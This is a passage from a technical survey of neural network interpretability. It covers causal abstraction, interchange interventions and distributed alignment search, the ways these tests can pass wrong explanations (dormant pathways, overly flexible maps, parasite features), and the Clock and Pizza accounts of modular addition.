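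The feature account should also hold when the dictionary changes. To test this, researchers can train one SAE with a different number of latents and another with the same number but a different random seed. The original latent may have split or absorbed part of another, so it is better to look for the group of latents with the most similar directions than for a single latent with the same label. Ablating the whole group should have a similar effect to ablating the original latent. If no group in the new dictionaries does, the feature may be a product of one training run.

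Finally, researchers should repeat both interventions in the original model, because a result from a replacement model may reflect errors in the replacement. To remove latent i, they can subtract fᵢdᵢ from the real activation, keep everything else, including ε, and run the rest of the model. The neuron ablation should use the same prompts and change the activation by a similar amount, since a larger change can do more damage whatever its direction. It also helps to make both changes together. If the joint effect is about the sum of the separate effects, the neurons and the feature probably contribute separately, but if it is much larger, each may compensate when only the other is removed.

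## Testing whether one explanation simplifies another

A neuron account and a feature account can describe the same part of a network without one simplifying the other. One account simplifies another only if it makes the same predictions in less detail, for interventions as well as ordinary inputs. Causal abstraction is the theory of when this holds. Rubenstein and colleagues published one of its central definitions in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern added a stricter one in 2019. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to quantities spread over many neurons.

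### Explanations as causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with a mechanism for each one, meaning a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces it with a constant. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

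h₁ = x + y

h₂ = x − y

output = h₁ + h₂ = 2x

An explanation of the network is also a causal model, ideally with fewer variables. An obvious candidate here is

V = x

output = 2V

This simple model gives the right output for every input, but so does any other formula that works out to 2x. Matching outputs therefore don't show that anything inside the network corresponds to V, and we have to intervene on the network to find out.

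Comparing the two models takes two maps. The state map τ converts a state of the network into a state of the simple model, and the intervention map ω does the same for interventions. The simple model M* is an exact transformation of the network M if

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω covers. Solve(M_I) is the state of the network after intervention I. On the left, we intervene on the network and then abstract the result. On the right, we abstract the intervention and then run the simple model. The two have to agree.

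Let τ compute V as (h₁ + h₂)/2. If we set h₁ to 6 and h₂ to 4, the network outputs 10, and τ gives V = 5. If we set V to 5 in the simple model, it also outputs 10. The two outputs match for any other pair of values too, because the output is always twice (h₁ + h₂)/2.

The map ω doesn't have to cover every intervention, so a claim of exactness applies only to the interventions that ω covers. If ω covers only the choice of inputs, exactness requires no more than correct outputs.

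### Constructive and approximate abstraction

Constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's stricter notion, assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of network variables. The groups may not overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

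One example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three neurons compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the neurons are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. We can leave out the third neuron by computing x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs, and merge the first two into one variable. We can then merge that variable's values into two, one for when x₁ is larger and one for when it isn't. The resulting simple model outputs x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second.

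The simple model gives the right output for every input, but it isn't the exact abstraction that Geiger and colleagues present it as, because the last merge discards information the network uses. Suppose we run the network on 7 and 4 but give the first two neurons the values they have for 9 and 1, which are 8 and 0. The answer to "is x₁ larger?" is still yes, so the simple model predicts 7. The network outputs (8 + 0 + 11)/2 = 9.5, because it uses the size of the gap as well as its sign.

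Explanations of real networks are rarely exact, so researchers measure how far off they are. To do this, they choose a distance between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the distances, such as the average or the maximum. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the detailed model adds two whole numbers and the simple one adds only their last digits. For 7 + 8, the true last digit is 5, but the simple model gives 15. It is off by 10 in this way for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5, the maximum is 10, and 55% of predictions are correct. Because these measures differ, researchers who report only one should specify which they used.

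### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention applies activation patching to both the network and the simple model. We patch part of the network's state from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, and do the same with the corresponding variable in the simple model. The two outputs should match.

In the two-neuron network, a base input of (3, 1) gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 2 and an output of 6. A source input of (5, 2) gives h₁ = 7, h₂ = 3 and an output of 10. Swapping in the source's value of V changes V from 3 to 5, so the simple model predicts 10.

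| What we swap | h₁ and h₂ afterwards | Network's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron h₁ | 7 and 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Neuron h₂ | 4 and 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Direction (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 6 and 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole layer | 7 and 3 | 10 | 10 |

The accounts in which h₁ or h₂ stands for x both fail. We could have ruled out h₁ without a swap, because the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 2) both give h₁ = 4 but have different values of x. The account in which the direction stands for x passes, because the direction's value is x and swapping it leaves the other direction, (h₁ − h₂)/2 = y, unchanged.

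Swapping the whole layer also gives 10, but it would do so in any network where all information passes through that layer, because the rest of the network then receives exactly what it received on the source input. The claim that the layer contains x is true, but the layer also contains y, and the swap changes both. If the network had a second output, h₁ − h₂ = 2y, swapping the layer would change that output from 2 to 4, while swapping only the direction would leave it at 2.

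Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the simple model's. When base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. IIA depends on which pairs of inputs we choose. With (5, 3) as the source, h₁ is 8 and h₂ is 2. Swapping h₁ into the base run gives 8 + 2 = 10, which matches the simple model's output even though the h₁ account is wrong. This happens whenever h₂ is the same in both runs, so a dataset made only of such pairs would give the h₁ account an IIA of 100%.

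Geiger and colleagues test a larger case, in which a network takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. They built the network by hand so that four neurons represented each variable. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each variable, and the network gave the same output as the simple model for all of them.

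### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which direction stands for V. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in a separate paper, learns it from examples:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors with the same matrix.
2. Swap the rotated coordinates assigned to V, leaving the others alone.
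3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the simple model's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch.

For the two-neuron network, the right rotation is 45 degrees, but one pair of inputs isn't enough to find it. The base and source runs above differ by 3 in h₁ and 1 in h₂, so a swap along the direction (3, 1) copies the whole difference and also gives 10. With a second source, (5, 1), the right direction still gives 10, but (3, 1) gives 9.2. This is why DAS needs many pairs for training and new ones for the final test.

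A swap along a direction is not a hard intervention on the neurons, because it doesn't set them to fixed values. Setting V to 5 makes the neurons 6 and 4 when y = 1, but 7 and 3 when y = 2. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that depend on the network's existing mechanisms, as long as they behave like hard ones in two respects. The order in which we set two different variables must not matter, and if we set the same variable twice, the second setting must override the first. Setting V and y along their directions meets both conditions, but adding 1 to h₁ fails the second, because doing it twice adds 2.

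When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, the simple model was not apparent from the network's weights, but DAS found a rotation under which the simple model was a constructive abstraction of the network. Restricting the map to rotations matters because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any explanation pass the test.

### Chaining explanations from fine to coarse

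Explanations often come in a series, for example from neurons to features to a short algorithm. If each step is exact, the whole chain is exact too, a result that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. In the two-neuron network, suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 5. We can simplify the network to V = x, and then simplify V to whether x is odd, which predicts whether the output leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Both steps are exact, so the second simplification is also an exact account of the network.

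When the steps are approximate, their errors can add up. If a feature account disagrees with the network on 5% of tests, and an algorithm disagrees with the feature account on 10%, then the algorithm disagrees with the network on at most 15%. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that any good measure of error should have this property, and gives one that does. The total can be smaller than the sum, since an error in the feature account doesn't add to the total if it affects only details that the algorithm leaves out.

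The bound assumes that the tests at the two steps correspond. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a version for average errors. It requires that translating the interventions used at one step gives the interventions used at the next, with the same frequencies. If one team tests its features on short prompts and another tests its algorithm on long ones, we can't add their error rates. The proof works for total variation distance but not for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many circuit studies use, because that divergence doesn't satisfy an inequality the proof relies on.

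An explanation with several stages needs a test from beginning to end as well as a test of each link. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) shows that in a model with randomness, an abstraction can have zero error from X to Y and from Y to Z, yet still get the effect of X on Z wrong. The separate tests lose information about how the two links are related.

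### When neither explanation simplifies the other

Two simplifications of the same network can both be exact without either being an abstraction of the other. For example, one could track only whether x is odd, and another only whether x is at least 3, which predicts whether the output is at least 6. Both are exact, but knowing whether x is odd doesn't tell us whether it is at least 3, or the other way around.

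The same can happen when two teams use different units. Suppose one team says that h₁ carries x + y and that the output adds x − y to it. This account correctly predicts the 9 in the table. The other team says that the direction (h₁ + h₂)/2 carries x, and correctly predicts the 10. Neither h₁ nor x determines the other, so no function maps either one to the other. To reconcile the accounts, we need a more detailed model that contains both, which here is the pair of neurons.

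If we can't translate one published explanation into another, that isn't evidence that either is wrong. If a translation exists, we can estimate how closely the two explanations should agree. For example, if one matches the network on 95% of tests and the other matches it on 90% of the same tests, they should match each other on at least 85%.

### Partial explanations and changes of coordinates

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) extends the theory by separating two things an explanation can specify. The first is where to intervene, for instance that changing V means changing a certain direction. The second is what a particular setting means, for instance that h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 4 amounts to V = 5. Since h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 3 also amounts to V = 5, one intervention on the simple model can correspond to many on the network. Two teams could agree on the location of a variable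 and still disagree about which activations count as which value.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which every mechanism of the simple model corresponds to a particular piece of the detailed one. In the two-neuron network, V = x corresponds to the step from the inputs to the direction, and output = 2V corresponds to the step from the direction to the output. Such a match would let researchers compare two explanations piece by piece, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet the requirement.

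Ordinary abstraction requires every variable of the simple model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. This is a problem when one paper explains only the attention heads behind a behavior and another only the MLP blocks. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) drops the requirement, so that several detailed models can each map into part of a coarser one. For example, one model of a forest covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, while another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Merging the two deer species lets both models fit into a single model of the ecosystem. The paper uses the method to combine datasets rather than to study neural networks, but it suggests a way to combine partial explanations of a network. The explanations would need to share some variables, because otherwise we couldn't tell how the parts depend on each other.

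Two training runs may learn features that span the same two-dimensional subspace but describe it with different axes. In the third paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which changes of coordinates are harmless when each concept corresponds to a block of coordinates. They prove that reversible changes within a block, and moving coordinates to new positions, preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks, provided that researchers update the map to match. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though not necessarily the one a researcher cares about. For example, rotating h₁ and h₂ is harmless if they form one block, but mixes the blocks if each is its own.

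When a concept occupies a block, researchers should therefore intervene on the whole block, because another training run might not reproduce its individual coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate this with small autoencoders trained on artificial data. They translated edits from one model to four others, and the normalized error rose only from about 0.007 to between 0.009 and 0.012. However, they excluded six other models that reconstructed the data poorly, and the autoencoders' design matched how the data were generated, so features in a language model may not transfer as well.

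### Causal emergence as a measure of the best level

When several levels of description are valid, one can still be better than the others. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. "Red" is the better level of description because it includes only the detail that affects whether the bird pecks.

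Causal emergence is an attempt to turn this idea into a number. Hoel and colleagues introduced it in 2013, and Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revised it. The theory deals with systems that move between n states with fixed probabilities. Imagine putting the system into each state equally often and recording where it goes next. Then

determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state, given the current one) / log₂ n

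degeneracy = 1 − (overall entropy of the next state) / log₂ n

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor. Degeneracy is 0 if all next states are equally common, and it grows as more states lead to the same few successors. In the 2013 theory, the level chosen is the one with the most effective information. The 2025 version drops the factor log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and measures gains in determinism minus degeneracy along a path from fine to coarse levels.

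The two versions can disagree. Suppose a system has four states. It moves at random among three of them, but if it is in the fourth, it stays there. We can group the first three into one state. One of Hoel's own examples has eight states in two sets of four. The system moves at random within the set it starts in, and we can group each set into one state.

| System | Effective information, detailed | Effective information, grouped | Determinism minus degeneracy, detailed | Determinism minus degeneracy, grouped |
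|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.41 | 1 |
| Eight states | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |

Grouping removes the randomness in both systems. The old measure shows a gain only in the first system, while the new one shows a gain in both. Hoel considers this an advantage of the revision.

Critics objected to the assumption that every state is equally likely. Hoel replies that in the new version, gains can appear even when states are weighted by how often they actually occur. The objection still matters for neural networks, because most combinations of activations never occur, and a score that averages over them could describe behavior that no input produces. A forward pass is also normally deterministic, so any gain would have to come from the other source of emergence, different states leading to the same result.

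Searching for the best level is also impractical. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and Hoel relies on shortcuts for larger systems. The theory follows only one path from fine to coarse at a time, and Hoel acknowledges that the work of combining incompatible paths is unfinished. Someone choosing between an explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of directions faces this problem.

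A high score also doesn't mean a level contains what the reader needs. In the two-neuron network, x can be described by its value, by whether it is odd, or by whether it is at least 3. Each description perfectly determines its own version of the output, and no two values within a description lead to the same result, so all three score 1 for determinism minus degeneracy. Hoel's rule breaks ties in favor of the most detailed description, but the third may be more useful to someone who only needs to know whether the output will exceed a limit.

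### Which measures detect a wrong explanation

Deciding which level of explanation is best requires first knowing whether the explanation at each level is correct. Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures of correctness on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a written program. They compared each correct explanation with deliberately broken ones. Measures based on matching outputs, or on the information in a system's internal states, could not reliably distinguish the two. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but not all of them did well.

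In six further tests, each built around a subtle mistake, IIA detected two of the mistakes, while a new measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. CAE applies random interventions, often to several variables at once, and averages the distance between the simple model's prediction and the detailed system's result, translated into the simple model's variables. It can score internal variables as well as outputs, and it also intervenes on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. In the two-neuron network, an explanation based on V can leave out the direction for y because changing y doesn't affect the output, but an explanation that uses h₁ and leaves out h₂ would fail.

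Under the explanation in one of the six tests, the output copies a variable m, and two other variables, a and b, do nothing. In the broken case, the output also switches on when a and b differ. They differ only if someone disturbs them, so a test that only swaps m misses this backup route. This is a realistic concern because GPT-2 small has backup heads.

IIA's score of two out of six is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. In one of the tests it failed, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation uses m = 3x and adjusts the next step to compensate. With a map that multiplies m by 1.5, this is the same explanation in different units, so IIA's result is arguably correct. In another, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, but in the explanation y depends directly on x and not on m. Taking m from a run with x = 2 and inserting it into a run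 with x = 1 should change y from 5 to 8, whereas under the explanation y would stay the same. An IIA test that included this swap would detect the mistake, so the result may partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues implemented the measure.

CAE takes the map between the two models as given, so it can't rule out a map contrived to pass the test. Only two of the ten systems have left-out variables to disturb, so the evidence for that part of the test comes mainly from the six constructed cases.

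About 30 random interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong explanations, but rare mistakes take more. In the compiled transformer, which ranks the tokens in a list, one wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, and the number of tests needed to expose it grew in proportion to the length of the list. If an explanation is wrong for one intervention in a hundred, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of catching the error.

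## What passing a causal abstraction test does not show

Running more tests increases the chance of finding a wrong prediction. But an explanation can correctly predict the result of every swap and still misdescribe the network, and several rival explanations can do this at once. Two accounts in different units can therefore both score 100% on interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) without both being right.

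### Many explanations of one small network

The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could check every circuit in it.

The first search for explanations started from circuits. Running each subnetwork alone identified 85 that computed XOR without error. Labeling every neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations, such as AND or OR, gave an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. It found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of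 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The same neuron can fit different labels, depending on which activations we count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only one is 1, and 1.1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.2 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.8.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction leveled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with the full earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that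 many.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many such pairs would predict the same outputs under every intervention. The OR and AND labels can both be true simplifications of a neuron with three values, just as "x is odd" and "x is at least 3" were both exact for the two-neuron network. A network may also compute a value in one layer and pass it to the next, so that both placements are correct. The counts therefore overstate how many explanations contradict one another, but they still show that a perfect score doesn't justify calling an algorithm the only correct one.

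Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. This is reasonable when people know in advance how they will use the explanation. It helps less when they need to know how the network will respond to something nobody has tried, because explanations that have agreed so far may then make different predictions. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, since having one fewer node is a poor reason to choose one explanation over a very different one.

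### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps values between two prompts along one direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a swap can make a component seem to carry information that the model doesn't get from it, even though it looks more precise than swapping the whole component. This can happen when the swapped direction lies halfway between two perpendicular directions. The first has different values on the two prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The second, which they call dormant, could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. The direction halfway between them has different values on the two prompts and also affects the output.

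Suppose an MLP block has two neurons, and later layers read only h₂. The activations (h₁, h₂) are (4, 0) on plural prompts and (−4, 0) on singular ones. Swapping either neuron from a plural prompt into a singular one has no effect on the output, and neither does swapping both. But if we swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, we get

new activation = base + [v · (source − base)] v = (−4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4)

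h₂ is now 4, a value it had on neither prompt. If that is enough to make the model produce a plural verb, the diagonal direction passes the test as the place where the model stores grammatical number.

This can happen in real MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on anything later. On the indirect-object task, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes very little. Editing a fact in a model's weights may also activate a dormant pathway, which would explain why such edits can succeed even in layers that don't store the fact.

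The paper doesn't reject the method. It also reports a direction that does encode position, confirmed by studying both how the model uses the direction and how it affects the output. The paper argues that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and others, who had worked on DAS, replied in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a real representation can lie partly in the null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose the activations in the example were (4, 4) for plural and (−4, −4) for singular. The model would then store grammatical number along the diagonal, even though later layers still read only h₂. Wu and colleagues also argued that a direction found by DAS remains useful because it predicts and controls the output.

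They are right that using the null space is not in itself a fault, but swapping neurons separates the two cases. If the model really stores number along the diagonal, swapping either h₂ alone or both neurons changes the verb. In the dormant case, neither swap has any effect.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations, which assumes that a model represents each variable along straight directions. Some evidence contradicts this. Language models appear to store the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, for example, so researchers have reason to try more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

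- The inputs are countable, as strings of tokens are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right output on ordinary inputs.

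Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to meet it in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Because no two inputs share an activation, the map can assign every activation its own number in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input, so we can use any one of them to look up the value of any variable in the algorithm.

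Suppose the base is input 3 on a list, the source is input 8, and we swap the coordinate that stands for variable V. That coordinate now identifies input 8 and the others identify input 3. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can define the map to translate it back into any unused activation. We choose one that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts for input 3 with V taken from input 8. There are infinitely many such activations, so we can do this for every mixture, which makes the map in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

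Such maps can also be learned, to some extent. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one variable, whether the giver was the first or the second person named, and they trained a reversible neural network as the map. The map reached 100% IIA even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network performs the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The score of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

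The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it. In a small network that compared vectors, the researchers tested an algorithm that only stores the first vector. Its IIA stayed near chance, at about 50%, with every kind of map. A flexible map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted more than 99% of them, but when trained on 1.28 million examples, it never fitted more than 55% of them.

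Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. A flexible map can therefore provide evidence if it fails on models that can't be running the algorithm. But nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. A map that is too simple will miss a variable stored on a curve, and one that is too complex can supply the algorithm itself.

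### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues consider a made-up rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural: "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A model that handles verbs normally can be given an extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. If the neuron has no connections to later layers, the model behaves exactly as before. But a map that combines this neuron with the direction that controls the verb makes the model appear to follow the gender rule. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

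The dormant pathway is a special case. In general, the model can use the direction that separates the inputs for something else, as it uses gender to choose pronouns. The direction that changes the output can also be in normal use. So the swap may produce an activation that is ordinary for other inputs, and a check for unusual activations could miss it.

Linear maps are easier to fool than rotations because they can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

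new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] w, where r · w = 1

With a rotation, r and w have to be the same. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The second controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is positive. Both subjects are singular, so it is −2 for both. We swap from "woman" into "man" with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2):

(−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 2)

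The verb becomes plural. A rotation with equal shares of both directions could only swap along the diagonal here, which gives (0, −1) and leaves the verb singular. But if gender were −3 or +3 instead of −1 or +1, the diagonal swap would give (0, 1) and a plural verb.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always join two such directions if

gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

The proof works only if the classes are far apart compared with the variation within them. Along the direction that separates the inputs, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away, and values within a class differ by at most "spread". Along the direction that changes the output, the output is fixed beyond a threshold t on either side of zero. No activation is farther from zero than "max" or closer to a threshold than "gap". The model must also be right on ordinary inputs, because swapping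 between two inputs of the same class doesn't change the output. Rotations must meet stricter conditions, including d > max + t.

The researchers tested this on real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activation and then applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, swapping along the direction this map found made gender control the verb. They scored swaps on a logarithmic scale, where 3.6 means the target word becomes about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with this map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation scored slightly higher, at 2.53 against 2.46, so rotations may find parasite features too.

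A simple check without any swaps would show that the gender rule is wrong, because the model normally continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The experiment didn't penalize this error because it counted an unchanged output as correct when both subjects had the same gender.

### A carry that may not be one

Two-digit addition is a more serious case, because Llama 3.1 8B normally gets more than 99% of these sums right. One hypothesis in the MIB benchmark was that the model uses a carry variable, as people do on paper. If so, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which does, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test, most successfully in layer 20.

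Sutter and colleagues then looked for signs that the map had joined two unrelated directions. They removed the two-dimensional subspace it had found, and the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. Within the subspace, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer. When they repeated this for ordinary subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the two directions aligned.

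Finally, they trained the map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 10. This result is the most convincing, since a carry in real addition never changes the answer by 3. If the map passes the test as easily for 3 as for 10, passing it for 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds.

The ablation result is weaker, because other parts of the model might compensate for the loss. None of this rules out a carry variable, which the model could store in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues also don't define "unrelated" in general. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and a change of 10 are related in arithmetic, so here the argument depends on the experiments.

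The reply that an explanation only needs to be useful is also less persuasive here. If the subspace held the only copy of the carry, removing the subspace should ruin the sums that need a carry, but it doesn't.

### Which checks catch which failures

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations | Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm | Dormant pathways and some parasite features |
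| Test on new names or words | Maps that memorize the training inputs | Parasite features |
| Repeat the test on an untrained model | Maps that supply the algorithm themselves | Parasite features |
| Test whether the directions work independently | Dormant pathways and parasite features | Cases where other parts of the model compensate |
| Compare sets of implementations | Different algorithms behind the same outputs | What either algorithm is |

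A map restricted to rotations can miss a variable that the model stores on a curve. The restriction also doesn't rule out dormant pathways, which researchers first found with rotations.

Testing on new inputs doesn't expose a parasite feature if the direction that separates the old inputs also separates the new ones. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They trained a map to make the topic (entertainment or food) control the answer instead of the adjectives. The map still scored 3.6 on test sentences with nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data.

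Testing an untrained model is a good way to check whether a map is too flexible, because if the map scores 100% on random weights, the score must come from the map itself. This control works poorly for parasite features, because a trained model has directions that change its output in specific ways, such as lowering a sum by 10, and an untrained model probably doesn't. A parasite feature could therefore pass the test on the trained model and fail it on the untrained one, just as a real feature would.

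Independent checks are the most useful for a direction that has already passed the test. If swapping the whole component has less effect than swapping one direction inside it, a dormant pathway is a likely reason. Researchers can also try to link the variable to an effect it shouldn't have, as with the carry that changes a sum by 3. If that works equally well, the original result is weak evidence. Ablation also helps, but it can make a real feature look unnecessary when the network has a backup for it.

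None of these checks guarantees that only one explanation will pass. Sun and Toneva's alternative doesn't require fitting a map between a network and an algorithm. They make variants of each of two networks by changing parts outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then test whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network.

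One test of the method used six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The test used 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. The average similarity score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore distinguish algorithms that give nearly identical outputs. To choose between two explanations of one network, researchers could build transformers that implement each explanation and see which group the network resembles more.

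The method needs a circuit to determine which parts are safe to change, and a network can have many circuits. The same score can also mean different things in different experiments. Comparing GPT-2's general next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, which is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms. To interpret a score, researchers need scores for similar networks known to use the same algorithm and for others known not to.

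## Networks trained on modular and group arithmetic

Researchers have disagreed twice about how small networks trained on arithmetic work, once over addition and once over combining permutations. They disagreed even though they can inspect every weight and run every possible input, which should make these networks the easiest to explain.

Modular addition wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. For addition modulo p, the network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and outputs a logit for each possible answer c. Several of the studies use p = 59, so only 3,481 input pairs are possible.

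### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer does this. Their account is now called the Clock, and researchers have since proposed a version of it for language models. The network first places each number on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs and combines the products into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), which amounts to adding the two angles. The last step is

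logit for c = cos w(a + b − c)

The logit for c is largest when c is the right answer. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock at frequency k = 1, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the logits.

The Clock needs multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues attributed to attention. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a transformer whose attention is fixed and gives both inputs equal weight, so it can't multiply them this way. They found that it averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 10 and 3 it lies at 15°, and for 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the center. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the center, so the network only has to work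 out which line a point is on. That takes an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The result is

logit for c = |cos w(a − b)/2| cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the center. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. It is zero for opposite points, so 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

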